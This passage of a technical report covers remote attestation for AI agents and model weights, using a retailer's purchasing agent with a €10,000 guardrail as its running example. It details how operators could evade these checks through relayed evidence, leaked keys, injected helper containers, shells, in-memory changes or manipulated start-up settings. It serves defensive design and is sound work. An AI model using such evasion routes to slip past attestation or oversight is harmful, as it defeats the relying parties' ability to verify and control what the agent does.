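In Confidential Containers, a settings document called init-data provides this tie. According to CNCF's *Automating Confidential Containers (CoCo) infrastructure with Kyverno* (2026), it contains the verifier's details, a policy on permitted container images, and rules for the program that carries out the host's requests inside the virtual machine. The untrusted host delivers the document, but the hardware report includes the document's hash, so the payments company can detect changes to it. *Confidential Containers Self-assessment* (Ylinen and Feldman-Fizthum, 2024) explains that the virtual machine downloads and unpacks the images itself because the host could otherwise see their contents.

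C8s (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) can also give each pod its own machine, but its other design protects the whole node. A measured program on the node intercepts every container before it starts, compares its image hash with a signed list, and blocks the container if the hash is not on the list. A certificate service, running in its own confidential virtual machine, then issues each pod a certificate based on the node's hardware report and a statement about the pod. Software on the node signs that statement, which names the pod's image and public key.

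| | Protected machine per pod | Protected node with an approved list |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware isolation | Around each pod | Around the node, whose pods share an operating system |
| Tie to the image | Policy or signing key in the measured settings | List that measured software enforces |
| Extra memory | A few hundred megabytes per pod | Little |
| Start-up | A virtual machine has to boot, which can add tens of seconds in a cloud | Seconds |
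| GPUs | A whole GPU or hardware partition per pod | Several pods can share one |

If all the pods belong to one company, a protected node uses less memory than separate machines. At 300 megabytes each, separate machines for fifty pods would use 15 gigabytes before any agent started. But only ordinary Linux controls separate the pods on a protected node. An intruder who broke into the retailer's web shop on the same node could exploit a Linux flaw to reach the guardrail's memory, and the evidence would still be correct. The payments company could accept a protected node provided the node runs only the purchasing agent.

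In C8s's per-pod design, the measured settings can either list exact image hashes or include a public key, in which case the pod accepts any image signed with the matching private key. Listing hashes gives stronger evidence, but the list changes with every release. A key suits weekly updates, but the evidence then shows only that whoever holds the private key approved the image. If the retailer holds it, the payments company learns only that the retailer approved the image.

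### From scheduling to key release

NVIDIA sets out how a model provider can release a decryption key to a pod on somebody else's cluster. The payments company could use much the same sequence for the credential that the agent needs to submit orders:

1. The auditor approves the agent's image and the init-data. The payments company stores the credential with a key broker, a service that releases secrets only under set conditions, and registers the reference values there.
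2. The retailer asks Kubernetes for a pod of the confidential type.
3. The control plane picks a node with suitable hardware, and the node launches a confidential virtual machine for the pod.
4. The virtual machine downloads the container image and checks it against the policy in the init-data.
5. Software inside the virtual machine asks the broker for the credential. The broker replies with a nonce.
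6. The virtual machine returns a signed report that includes the nonce, the measurement, the hash of the init-data and a fresh public key. If the pod uses a GPU, it adds the GPU's report.
7. The broker has the verifier check all this against the reference values. It refuses old evidence, unexpected firmware and disabled security features.
8. The broker encrypts the credential so that only this virtual machine can read it. The agent can now submit orders.

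Red Hat (2026) explains that Confidential Containers has a companion project, Trustee, that provides both the verifier and the broker. The payments company should run Trustee itself or choose who does, because if the retailer runs it, the retailer decides which evidence is good enough.

Releasing a key on a protected node is more awkward, because the container that fetches a secret usually starts before the program that will use it. The broker in C8s therefore waits to release the secret until all the pod's main containers are running and match a single approved entry. An agent that needs the secret in a preparatory container will wait forever, because that container has to finish before the main ones start.

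C8s also lets the owner of a secret keep control of it. Under the arrangement Asad and colleagues recommend, the payments company would hold the credential on its own server, check the hardware report independently and encrypt the credential to the pod's public key. C8s would pass on the encrypted copy without being able to read it. This is safer than trusting a broker on the retailer's cluster because the payments company could refuse any single release, but the company would have to keep its server available whenever a new pod started.

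### How an altered pod can pass

A pod can contain several containers that share files and network connections, so someone who commands the control plane might add a helper container that copies the credential. C8s blocks any image that is not on the approved list, but Confidential AI admits that it does not check which listed images run together. A debugging tool approved for a test pod could therefore be added to the guardrail's pod. If it were added before the credential arrived, the broker would refuse to release the credential, because the pod would no longer match one approved entry. If it were added afterwards, it might go unnoticed, so the payments company should insist that the list for a production node contains no debugging tools.

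Start-up settings are another weak point, because an image's hash does not cover the options that Kubernetes passes to a container when it starts. If the guardrail takes its limit from one of these options, the retailer could start the approved image with a limit of €100,000. C8s can fix the command line for each image, but many programs take their settings from environment variables instead, and C8s can at most restrict the names of those variables, not their values. Building the €10,000 limit into the image avoids the problem. Contrast, made by the confidential-computing company Edgeless Systems, takes a broader approach. Its policy describes how a pod must be configured and also serves as the pod's identity, so a pod with an unlisted policy gets no certificate.

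Kubernetes administrators can also open a command shell in a running pod, usually to investigate a fault. The retailer could use a shell to change the guardrail's settings after the credential had arrived, without changing the launch measurement. Confidential Containers can prevent this, because the host can open a shell only through the program inside the virtual machine, which can refuse the request. However, Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* warns that the default rules are permissive and tells operators to disable shell requests at a minimum. Red Hat aims to make restrictive rules the default, since users might otherwise leave shells enabled by accident. The Confidential Containers documentation also shows how to permit only named harmless commands. Because these rules are in the init-data, the payments company can read them and check their hash against the report.

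A C8s protected node checks a container's image when the container starts. Opening a shell in an existing container does not start a new one, so the approved list does not protect against this. The payments company should ask how the node's measured software blocks shells, and refuse to release the credential if the only safeguard is an instruction to the retailer's staff not to use them.

The retailer also runs the control plane, either directly or through a cloud provider that follows its instructions. Edgeless Systems' *Confidential Kubernetes Security Analysis* points out that a compromised control plane can use the kubelet to reach all the data on a node, even when the hardware encrypts its memory. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2025), an industry group, describes clusters in which the customer, rather than an outside administrator, runs the control plane inside protected machines.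 This protects a retailer from its cloud provider, but it does not protect the payments company, because the retailer would be the customer running the control plane.

C8s does not protect the control plane, but it does not let the control plane determine which images may run. Asad and colleagues conclude that a hostile control plane could only disrupt the service. That seems optimistic given the software's own list of known gaps, and the conclusion does not cover a retailer that also holds the operator's key, which authorises changes to the list of approved images. Such a retailer could add an altered guardrail to the list, and C8s would accept it.

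The auditor should therefore hold that key. Otherwise, the payments company has to keep downloading the list and comparing it with what the auditor approved. C8s shows only the current list and the one before it, so a list with the altered guardrail would no longer be visible after two further changes. Asad and colleagues leave adding a complete, tamper-evident history to future work.

The payments company should also check how the retailer installed C8s. Until somebody enters the expected measurements, the encrypted network between pods accepts any machine with genuine confidential hardware, whatever software it runs. The retailer could connect a confidential virtual machine running a guardrail of the retailer's own choosing, and the other pods would trust it.

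## Collecting evidence from edge devices and customer-owned machines

Suppose the retailer moves its purchasing agent from the cloud to a small computer in the back room of each shop, along with an open-weight model small enough to run there. The agent can then prepare orders while the internet is down and send them once the connection returns. Engineers call this edge AI because the model runs close to where the data is produced instead of in a data centre. The payments company wants the same proof as before, but a shop computer can supply less of it than a rented server.

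The main difference from cloud servers is that people on site can open the case, plug in another device or carry the whole computer away. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) points out that a disconnected machine cannot receive revocations or new policies from a cloud service, so it has to check and restrict itself. A cheap computer may also lack a trusted execution environment (TEE).

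Age also causes trouble, because a shop computer, vehicle or factory controller may stay in service for ten years. *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates in Internet of Things (IoT) Devices* points out that a device needs a reliable way to install updates to stay secure that long. Every update needs a new reference value, so the payments company should ask who will publish these values if the maker stops supporting the device after five years.

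### From the factory to the first credential

The shop computer can produce its evidence in five steps:

1. At manufacture, the maker puts a unique key pair in the computer's security chip and issues a certificate for it. The retailer records which computer goes to which shop. Checking the certificate later makes it harder to pass off counterfeit hardware as genuine, a risk that the Trusted Computing Group links to complex supply chains.
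2. When the computer starts, verified boot (often called Secure Boot) checks the maker's signature on each piece of start-up software and refuses to run anything without a valid one.
3. Each stage also measures the next one before starting it, up to and including the agent program, the guardrail with its €10,000 limit, and the model weights.
4. When the computer is online, it answers the payments company's nonce with a signed report. IETF's *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Measured Component* provides a standard format for describing each measured component in such a report.
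5. If the report passes, the payments company sends the credential for submitting orders, encrypted so that only this computer can use it. A hospital could release patient data in the same way, and a model developer could release weights.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends most of these measures in its July 2026 guidance on edge AI. It advises operators to sign models, settings and agent logic, and to check the signatures before loading them. It also recommends tying a model's encryption to one device where possible, so that a stolen copy won't work elsewhere. It reserves credentials that depend on attestation for "higher-assurance environments".

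Verified boot works without a network, but it accepts any version with a valid signature. That includes an old version with a known flaw, unless the device also blocks downgrades. Measurement identifies the exact version, but it has no effect until somebody compares it with a reference value.

A TPM can make that comparison offline by sealing a key, which means encrypting it so that the chip will decrypt it only while its registers hold chosen values. In the toy hash chain, the approved guardrail gave a final value of 416 and the altered one gave 071. If the shop computer seals its payment credential to 416, it can't decrypt the credential after starting with the altered guardrail. The retailer has to reseal the credential to the new value before each update. If it forgets, every shop computer loses access to its credential, probably with nobody nearby who can fix it.

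Sealing also has no end date, so the chip will keep decrypting the credential for approved software even after someone finds a serious flaw in it. Microsoft therefore treats the release of a secret as a renewable lease, which expires unless fresh evidence still matches the approved state. The payments company could issue credentials that last three days. This would limit how long a flawed shop computer can submit orders, but also how long a sound one can stay offline.

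### A separate TPM, a virtual TPM or TrustZone

The strength of the signed report depends on where the computer keeps its signing key. Arm TrustZone, the third option in the table below, divides a processor into an ordinary part, which runs the operating system and most programs, and a protected part that ordinary programs cannot read.

| | Separate TPM | Virtual TPM | Arm TrustZone |
|---|---|---|---|
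| Form | A chip beside the processor | A program that imitates the chip | A protected part of the main processor |
| Who could misuse the signing key | Someone who extracts it from the chip | Whoever controls the host, unless a TEE protects the program | Whoever can load code into the protected part |
| Does it isolate the agent? | No | No | Only the code that runs in the protected part |
| Weak point once the case is open | The wires between chip and processor | The host's disk and memory | Memory chips, which TrustZone does not itself encrypt |
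| Best use | Recording what started | Machines without a chip, if the relying party trusts the host | Protecting a small guardrail and its keys |

Fedorkow and colleagues accept equivalent hardware in place of a TPM, so a relying party need not insist on a separate chip, but it should ask who controls the substitute. If a hospital runs a virtual TPM on its own server, the virtual TPM's reports can help the hospital find intruders. They are poor evidence for an AI developer that suspects the hospital, because the hospital's administrators control the program that signs them.

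TrustZone gives weaker protection than the TEEs in servers. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes TEEs as encrypting data before storing it in memory, but TrustZone only controls which programs can access memory, though some device makers add encryption. TrustZone also doesn't produce signed reports on its own, so the device maker has to supply the key and the attestation software.

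The protected part of the processor is usually too small for a language model, but it has room for a guardrail. Microsoft recommends a similar division, in which the model only proposes actions and a separate program with fixed rules decides which to allow. That program also holds the credentials, and the machine protects and attests it. In the shop, the protected part could hold the guardrail and the key that signs orders. If the retailer then changed the prompt or swapped the model, the device would still not sign any order above €10,000. This might be the best design for a cheap device, but the retailer would need help from the maker, which normally decides what may run in the protected part.

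Machines already in the field offer fewer choices. *From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence*, a presentation by Trzupek from the certificate company DigiCert, describes medical devices that hospitals bought years ago and cannot take out of service, and that regulators cleared as a fixed configuration. For devices without a TPM, Trzupek suggests a virtual TPM or, as a last resort, the identity certificate that the maker installed at the factory. A signature based on that certificate proves only what Trzupek calls "file state". The signature covers files that a program on the device has hashed, and an attacker who controls that program can make it return the old hashes.

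Trzupek proposes recording an old device's reference values once, "in a known-good state". It may be hard to know whether a scanner is in a good state after five years in a hospital. If someone has already altered it, the altered version becomes the standard, and a later repair will fail the check. Reference values from the maker's original software avoid this. Microsoft similarly wants changes made on site to appear as mismatches rather than quietly become the new baseline.

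The presentation also includes the log of a real deployment in which a key broker releases a model key. But the log begins with the setup of a confidential virtual machine and lists an Intel TDX register, so it demonstrates what Trzupek calls the easy case. Collecting evidence from old medical devices is still only planned.

### Releasing model weights to a customer's machine

So far, the party demanding proof has been a company that receives the operator's orders. A model owner may also need proof, because a customer that can copy the weights can use them without paying or pass them to a competitor. Suppose a developer licenses a diagnostic model to a hospital that insists on running it on its own server. A contract can forbid copying, but the developer has no technical means of enforcing it once the weights have left its data centre.

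OPAQUE, which developed TRACE, released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), a specification for protecting model weights on customer-owned machines. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes OPAQUE's Imran Siddique as saying that ordinary confidential AI protects the customer from the model, while "WCM protects the model from the customer." A customer, such as a hospital, receives the weights encrypted. Its server gets the decryption key only after proving that it will run an approved serving program, the software that loads the weights and answers requests.

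The manifest is a document that identifies the weights, lists the approved measurements of the serving program and specifies what evidence the hardware must supply, including evidence from a GPU where the parties require it. The developer signs it, and so does the custodian that operates the key-release service. The service keeps its own record of which manifest it trusts. Without that record, the hospital could write a more lenient manifest, sign it with two keys of its own and present it as valid.

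The exchange follows the same steps as releasing a credential to a pod. The service encrypts the key for the model weights with a public key in the evidence, so the hospital can't get a readable key by forwarding evidence from someone else's approved machine.

Siddique tested the key-release decision with OPAQUE's public example and reported the result in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The manifest was the same for both requests. The first request contained an approved measurement, and the service released the key. The second contained one changed measurement, representing a modified serving program, and the service refused it with the reason "measurement not in accepted_measurements".

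A release does not last forever, since the server has to renew its authorisation at agreed intervals. With an illustrative interval of 24 hours, the hospital's week might go like this:

| Time | Event | Measurement approved? | Authorisation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | Server starts | Yes | Valid until Tuesday 09:00 | Service releases the key |
| Monday 15:00 | Hospital adds a logging tool to the serving program and restarts it | No | A new release is needed | Service refuses the key |
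| Monday 16:00 | Hospital restores the approved program and restarts it | Yes | Valid until Tuesday 16:00 | Service releases the key |
| Tuesday 16:00 | Network failure has prevented renewal | Yes | Expired | Server must stop answering and wipe the key |

The logging tool may be harmless, but the service cannot verify that. If the hospital wants to keep it, the developer and the custodian must approve the new measurement and sign a manifest that includes it. On Tuesday the model stops even though nobody has altered anything.

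The serving program on the hospital's machine must carry out this last step itself. A reviewer must therefore confirm that the approved program enforces the deadline and that the hospital cannot extend it by setting a clock back. Siddique acknowledges that a program can mark its authorisation as expired without reliably erasing the key from memory. The reviewer should also look for any function that exports the weights, because an approved program with such a function will still pass every check. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* sets a useful standard, under which the platform's operator is responsible for keeping the machine available but should never hold unencrypted weights, model keys or the contents of decrypted memory.

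There is little public evidence that WCM works on a customer's premises. The example that Siddique ran uses invented attestation evidence and a placeholder key, and it loads no weights. The 91 public tests also use invented certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence, so passing them shows only that the program follows its own rules. According to Pogorelec, OPAQUE reports having run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers, but these were in Microsoft's and Google's clouds, where the customer cannot open the case. A hospital can open a server on its own premises, and Pogorelec notes that a valid signature does not show whether an attacker has extracted the signing key from the hardware. A developer whose weights are worth hundreds of millions of dollars should want more than WCM before sending them to a customer it does not trust.

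### When a check fails during a scan

Trzupek uses an MRI scanner with a diagnostic model to show that many parties may want proof from one machine. The AI developer wants to protect its weights, the hospital its patients' data, and the device maker its firmware. The regulator wants to know that the scanner runs the version it cleared, and a hash of the model can show this if measured software computes the hash. The patient may want assurance that nobody will use the scan to train another model. Attestation helps much less with this, because a TEE can block exports of its own data but cannot control copies in the hospital's records.

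Any of these parties might ask that the model stop as soon as a check fails. Trzupek warns that this rule is sensible for an office system but could be a safety hazard while a patient is in the scanner. The presentation recommends enforcing checks when the machine starts and when it requests a key, repeating them between procedures, and defining a clinically safe reduced mode in advance. DigiCert's general product diagram, by contrast, shows a model going offline instantly when its measurements change, so a hospital should make sure this setting is off.

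The reduced mode depends on what the model does. If the model only analyzes finished images, the scanner can keep working while a radiologist reads the images without the model's help. If the model helps control the scan, the machine needs a simpler approved program that can finish the procedure or stop it safely. Staff must be able to see which mode the scanner is in, or they may assume that no warning means the model checked the images and found nothing wrong.

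WCM's expiry rule can conflict with this advice, because an authorisation may run out during a procedure. Suppose each authorisation lasts four hours and the longest procedure takes 90 minutes. The scanner should start a procedure only if at least 90 minutes remain, so it should renew its authorisation no later than two and a half hours after the previous renewal. The developer gives up nothing, since the four-hour limit still applies.

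A strict stop rule also makes sabotage easy, since somebody could disable the scanner by unplugging a network cable. False alarms can disable it too. The Trusted Computing Group warns that one wrong attestation result can condemn AI hardware worth millions, and wants nearly every failure to reflect a genuine problem. A hospital with only one scanner has as much reason to avoid false alarms, so it should test each update's reference values before installing the update.

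In a factory, the safe fallback should not depend on the AI. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security gives the example of an attacker who raises a pressure alarm's threshold from 150 to 500 pounds per square inch. A measurement that covers the settings would reveal the change at the next check, but the pressure might rise before then. The Centre recommends independent protection such as emergency stops and spring-return valves, which work whatever the software does.

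### What an offline device can prove later

Suppose a shop is offline from 18:00 on Friday until 08:00 on Monday. Its agent prepares forty orders during that time, and the payments company wants to know whether the approved guardrail checked them. The company can send a new nonce on Monday, but the response will show only what the registers contain then, and any restart since the orders were prepared would have cleared the earlier values.

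The TPM's clock and restart counter help to fill the gap. LF Decentralized Trust Labs, in a proposal for timing computations, explains that nobody can turn a TPM 2.0 clock back without leaving detectable changes, and that the chip can sign its readings. The clock runs only while the chip has power. If the shop computer saves a signed report every hour, the payments company might receive these readings:

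| Report | TPM clock | Restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 18:00, with a nonce | 1,000 hours | 12 |
| Last saved report before the restart | 1,020 hours | 12 |
| First saved report after the restart | 1,021 hours | 13 |
| Monday 08:00, with a nonce | 1,050 hours | 13 |

The weekend lasted 62 hours, but the clock advanced by only 50, so the computer was off for about 12 hours. It restarted once, on Saturday afternoon or that night. If the saved reports and the event log match the reference values, the payments company knows which measured software started before and after the restart. A second restart, perhaps to run an altered guardrail for a few hours, would have raised the counter to 14.

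Without the saved reports, the company would know that the machine had restarted but not what had run before then. Hourly reports still leave a gap, because the restart erases any measurements made after the last report. An administrator may be able to set the clock forward to hide the 12 hours, but the counter would still show the restart. Chips also keep time imperfectly, so a discrepancy of a few minutes means little.

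*Time-Based Uni-Directional Attestation* (Fuchs, Birkholz and colleagues, 2020) proposed a more formal method, in which a device produces evidence tied to a trusted, synchronised time source without waiting for a nonce. This evidence can form a secure log of the device's past states. The last draft (Birkholz, McDonald and Bormann, 2022) expired without becoming a standard, so a contract would have to spell out the method.

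Even good reports don't show whether someone changed the guardrail in memory, whether somebody opened the case during the 12 hours without power, or whether the shop's stock sensors gave correct readings. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends signing logs and storing them until the device can send them, but a thief who takes the computer before then can destroy the only copy. Proof that arrives later also can't prevent harm done in the meantime, which matters more for a vehicle or a factory robot than for a purchasing agent whose orders are still waiting.

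Microsoft advises deferring or rechecking risky operations when a device cannot supply acceptable evidence. The payments company can do this with little extra work. On Monday it can require a restart and a fresh report, then have the newly verified guardrail recheck all forty orders before accepting any. The company can block orders above €10,000 without knowing what happened on Saturday night. An attacker could still have added smaller orders that look normal, so an employee should review those too.

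## Checking the evidence and deciding how long it stays valid

When the retailer's server returns a signed report, the verifier must check more than the signature. Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Use Cases and Properties for Integrating Remote Attestation with Secure Channel Protocols* that a "valid" attestation means only that the evidence is authentic and correctly signed. If a guardrail has been altered, a genuine chip will still sign an accurate report about it. After the verifier's checks, the payments company must decide how long to rely on the result.

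### The verifier's checklist

| Check | What the verifier looks for | What accepting a failure would allow |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Certificates | The signature leads back to the chip maker's root key, and the maker has revoked no certificate on the way | Anyone could write a report on a laptop, or sign one with a key known to have leaked |
| 2. Firmware | The version is at or above an agreed minimum | An attacker could use a published flaw to get at the protected memory |
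| 3. Debug settings | Debugging is off | The host could read the payment credential from memory |
| 4. Nonce | It is the one sent with this request | The retailer could replay a report from before it altered the guardrail |
| 5. Measurements | Every required layer matches a current reference value | Any software at all could pass, provided it ran on genuine hardware |
| 6. Connection | The report contains a key or secret belonging to this connection | One machine could pass off another machine's report as its own |

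The verifier checks the signature first because nothing else in the report can be trusted without it. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft, suggests a similar order for TPM evidence. The verifier first checks whether it has enough fresh, signed evidence, then examines the hardware, the machine's identity and the programs. If the hardware fails its check, the verifier doesn't examine the programs.

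The verifier should treat a missing field as a failure, because a verifier that refuses only reports marked "debugging on" would accept a report with no debug field. The verifier should choose the nonce itself, accept it only once and discard it after a minute or so. If the retailer could predict the nonce, it could collect a good report in advance and alter the guardrail afterwards.

Voit and colleagues advise returning the reason when the payments company refuses a connection. An honest retailer can then see, for example, that its firmware is out of date and update it.

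### Genuine evidence from the wrong machine

The sixth check guards against relay. Suppose the retailer keeps an approved machine, A, and runs an altered guardrail on another machine, B:

1. B connects to the payments company and receives a nonce.
2. B forwards the nonce to A.
3. A returns a genuine report that contains the nonce.
4. B presents the report as its own.

The first five checks pass because everything in the report is true of A. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out that a valid identity and valid evidence are not enough if they belong to different machines.

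The usual defence uses the key from the AMD procedure. The signed report includes a hash of A's public key, and the payments company requires the other end of the connection to prove it holds the matching private key. B can copy the report, but it fails this check because it can't copy the private key.

This works only if the key was generated inside A. *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) Architecture* (Ritz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) describes a key substitution attack, in which genuine evidence accompanies a key that the attested environment did not generate or protect. If the retailer made the key elsewhere and loaded a copy into A, it could give B a copy too. Whoever reviews the approved software should confirm that it generates the key itself and has no function for exporting it.

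The defence also fails if somebody extracts the key from A. Cocos AI, a system for running AI on confidential hardware, had this flaw in versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel chips, according to *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* in NVD, the US government's database of software flaws. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-33697* explains that Cocos AI tied its evidence to a temporary key but not to the connection, so anyone who had the key could relay the session. The flaw scores 7.5 out of 10 for severity, although the score assumes a complex attack by someone with local access. Arawa's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* (2026) reports that no patch existed at publication. It recommends keeping firmware current and validating every available field in the attestation report, which reduces the risk without removing it.

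Researchers disagree about how easily such a key could leak. *TEE Anchor* (2026) assumes it would take a physical attack. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) argues that poor random numbers could also make a key guessable. It cites AMD processors that could return insufficiently random values while reporting success, but does not show that this exposed any particular attested connection.

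If one program collects the evidence and a separate protected program deals with the payments company, the device needs a further check that both are running on the same machine. In *PRA-TLS* (2026), protected code on the side of each program derives a key from its machine's hardware. One side encrypts the nonce and the other decrypts it. If an attacker has forwarded the request to a second machine, the keys differ and decryption fails.

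### What the IETF has not settled

An IETF working group called SEAT is trying to standardise attestation over TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. Its charter calls for fresh evidence on each connection but rules out changes to TLS's existing messages or to the way it derives keys. In September 2026, the IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* page showed that the group had adopted only a document on use cases. Two rival protocols were still individual proposals.

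One proposal sends the evidence during the handshake, the opening exchange that sets up a connection, so the check finishes before any order can arrive. The other completes an ordinary handshake first and then ties the evidence to the established connection.

Sardar and colleagues used ProVerif, a program that searches security protocols for attacks, to test seven ways of tying evidence to a connection during the handshake. They found that an attacker with the temporary key could defeat all seven, including one that combines a nonce with the server's public key, much as the AMD procedure described earlier does. The researchers urge developers to switch to attestation after the handshake, and list Edgeless Systems' Contrast as still vulnerable. One vendor, Privasys, made the switch in September 2026.

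Sardar has a stake in the dispute, since the IETF agenda for the group's March meeting lists Sardar as a presenter of the rival proposal. But several vendors, including Edgeless Systems, have published security advisories about their own products, so the flaws are real. The analysis covers only servers that attest to clients. The retailer's agent would usually be the client when it submits orders, so the payments company should ask for a separate analysis of that case.

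Sheffer, Fossati and colleagues, who support handshake attestation, reported in March that they had redefined the value that ties evidence to the connection, partly to comply with the charter (*Early Attestation at SEAT, IETF-125*). Sardar and colleagues reply that the new value still contains no secret shared by the two ends, so it does not prevent relay.

When attestation happens after the handshake, the connection already works before the check has passed, so something must hold back the agent's orders until it does. Mihalcea and colleagues suggest a blocking phase, either in the application or in a thin layer of software beneath it.

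Proxies are a problem for both designs. Many companies put a proxy in front of their servers to spread the load, and the proxy ends the agent's encrypted connection and opens another one. A separate draft, *SEAT Proxies* (Ritz and colleagues, 2026), points out that this breaks the tie between the evidence and the connection, and proposes a way to remove the proxy from the path.

The payments company can't wait for all this. It can refuse any connection that comes without evidence and require the agent to sign each order with the key in the attested report, which works even through a proxy. Signing orders does not help if the key leaks, so where there is no proxy, the company should also ask for evidence tied to a secret from the established connection.

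### Who should verify

| Verifier | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The payments company | It relies on nobody else's judgement | It must maintain checking software for every type of chip |
| The retailer's cloud provider | It knows its own machines and firmware | It could approve a machine that its own staff had altered |
| The chip maker | It learns early about flaws and revoked keys | It does not know which guardrail the auditor approved |
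| An independent service | Many relying parties share the cost | One intruder could mislead all of them |

Ritz and colleagues note that a relying party using a remote verifier has to authenticate it and confirm that its policy matches the relying party's own requirements. Otherwise the payments company might receive a favourable result from a verifier that never checked the guardrail. The company should also never use checking software that the retailer's server supplies at the time of the check, because a malicious server can send code that always reports success. Ritz and colleagues give the example of a web page whose code verifies the server that sent it.

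An outside verifier can also see which machines the relying party deals with and when, as Mihalcea (2026) observes in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*. The evidence itself may reveal details of the retailer's hardware and software. Ritz and colleagues recommend encrypting the evidence so that only the verifier can read it, and keeping sensitive details out of the result.

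The payments company can use more than one verifier. Voit and colleagues allow a relying party to accept some of a verifier's conclusions and discard others. The company could use the chip maker's service for the first three checks and do its own comparison of the guardrail's measurement with the auditor's value. This seems the best arrangement for a company with a few software engineers, because the comparison is simple and another party's mistake would do the most harm there. A smaller company would probably need an independent service for everything.

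### Affirming, warning, contraindicated, none

Voit and colleagues propose a common vocabulary for results, so that a relying party doesn't have to learn each chip's format. The verifier separately grades up to eight aspects of the machine, including its hardware, its configuration, the programs it has loaded, and whether the host can read its memory. Each grade is a number that falls into one of four tiers. The decisions in the table are examples for the retailer's agent.

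| Tier | Standard codes | Example | Possible decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirming | 2 to 31 | The configuration is known and approved | Accept orders up to €10,000 |
| Warning | 32 to 95 | The hardware is genuine but has a known flaw | Accept orders up to €500 and set a date for the repair |
| Contraindicated | 96 to 127 | The machine has loaded a program known to be harmful | Refuse orders and review recent ones |
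| None | −1, 0 and 1 | The verifier malfunctioned or could not interpret the evidence | Try again, then apply the rules for an outage |

The payments company should decide in advance which aspects matter. Voit and colleagues suggest a procedure under which it would accept the agent only if every mandatory aspect is affirming and no disqualifying aspect is contraindicated. The company should also ignore conclusions that the hardware cannot support. A TPM does not isolate memory, so if a server has only a TPM, a verifier has no basis for affirming that the host cannot read the agent's memory.

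Codes in the same tier can differ in important ways. For loaded programs, codes 2 and 3 are both in the affirming tier. Code 3 means that the machine loaded only approved programs while it was starting, and code 2 means that it has also loaded only approved programs and files since then. An agent that installs plug-ins while it runs therefore needs code 2.

An altered guardrail may also be graded too mildly. If the verifier has never seen its hash, it assigns code 33 (unrecognised program), which is only a warning. A company that accepts warnings for payments up to €500 would then accept those payments from an agent with an altered guardrail. The code also doesn't identify the program, so an unapproved guardrail looks the same as a harmless new version of the agent. Voit and colleagues let the verifier attach supporting detail to a grade, and the payments company should require that detail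 so it can refuse unrecognised guardrails while being more lenient about other programs.

### How many payments fit between two checks

A good result describes the machine at one moment. Suppose a busier agent makes 40 payments a minute and the payments company checks it every hour. If somebody makes a detectable change immediately after a check, the number of payments affected before the next one is

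40 payments a minute × 60 minutes = 2,400

If the change comes at a random time, the average wait until the next check is half an hour, so the change affects 1,200 payments on average.

| Time between checks | Most payments affected | Average, with random timing |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 57,600 | 28,800 |
| 1 hour | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| 5 minutes | 200 | 100 |
| 1 minute | 40 | 20 |

The company should plan for the larger figure, because an attacker who knows the schedule will not choose a random time. At €50 each, 2,400 payments come to €120,000. Taking another ten minutes to act on a failed check would add 400 payments.

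Old results add to the delay in detecting a change. In the passport model, the retailer collects a result from the verifier and presents it later. If the payments company asks for a result every hour and accepts one up to an hour old, a change made just after the machine produced its evidence could go unnoticed for almost two hours, or 4,800 payments. The company should therefore limit the age of the evidence as well as the time between checks.

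With a fixed schedule, someone could also restart the machine with an altered guardrail and restore the approved one before the next check. Voit and colleagues recommend clearing all earlier results when a restart breaks the connection, so the altered machine would have to pass a new check before submitting anything. TLS can resume an old session without a full handshake, and Ritz and colleagues caution that earlier attestation doesn't carry over to a resumed session. The payments company should switch off resumption or demand new evidence each time a session resumes.

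Mihalcea also describes checks triggered by an action. Before initiating a payment, an AI agent would use the existing connection to send fresh evidence of its enabled capabilities, policy settings and permissions. At 40 payments a minute, this would mean a check every 1.5 seconds, so the company might reserve these checks for large payments.

Another option is to accept payments immediately but hold the money until the next check passes. Ritz and colleagues point out that a failed check cannot protect anything the two sides have already exchanged. Payments that have not settled can still be cancelled, so with an hour's delay, a failed check would mean reviewing 2,400 payments instead of possibly losing them.

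### When repeating the check reveals nothing

These calculations apply only to changes that alter the evidence. If an attacker exploits a flaw in the running guardrail and changes its limit in memory, the launch measurement stays the same. The payments company could check every minute and still receive the correct value. If someone discovered the attack by other means three weeks later, the agent would have made about 1.2 million payments since the attack began.

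Measuring the machine while it runs catches some of these attacks, because an intruder who exploits the guardrail will often start another program or change a file. Mihalcea adds checks on settings that can change during operation, such as whether the machine is still in an approved security mode. An attacker who works entirely inside the memory of an approved program may still leave no trace. Mihalcea knows of no current system that can assure a relying party that every change follows an accepted policy, and notes that frequent checks shorten the time between checking and use but cannot eliminate it.

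A forced restart removes a change in memory whether or not anybody has detected it. With a restart every night, one intrusion of this kind can affect at most 57,600 payments. If the retailer runs many pods, it can keep trading during the restarts by starting a new pod, waiting for it to pass the check, sending it the new orders and shutting down an old one.

However, the restart does not repair the flaw. An attacker who can break in again ten minutes after each nightly restart would still control the agent for 1,430 of the day's 1,440 minutes. Restarts are most useful against attacks that are slow or hard to repeat, and they give the retailer time to install a fix. But they don't erase the agent's saved notes, so a false bank account number there would survive.

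The payments company should also ask for evidence of the restart, which a TPM's signed restart counter can supply. AMD's secure processor generates a new identifier for each launch and includes it in its report, so an unchanged identifier shows that the confidential virtual machine has not restarted.

### Updates, expired values and outages

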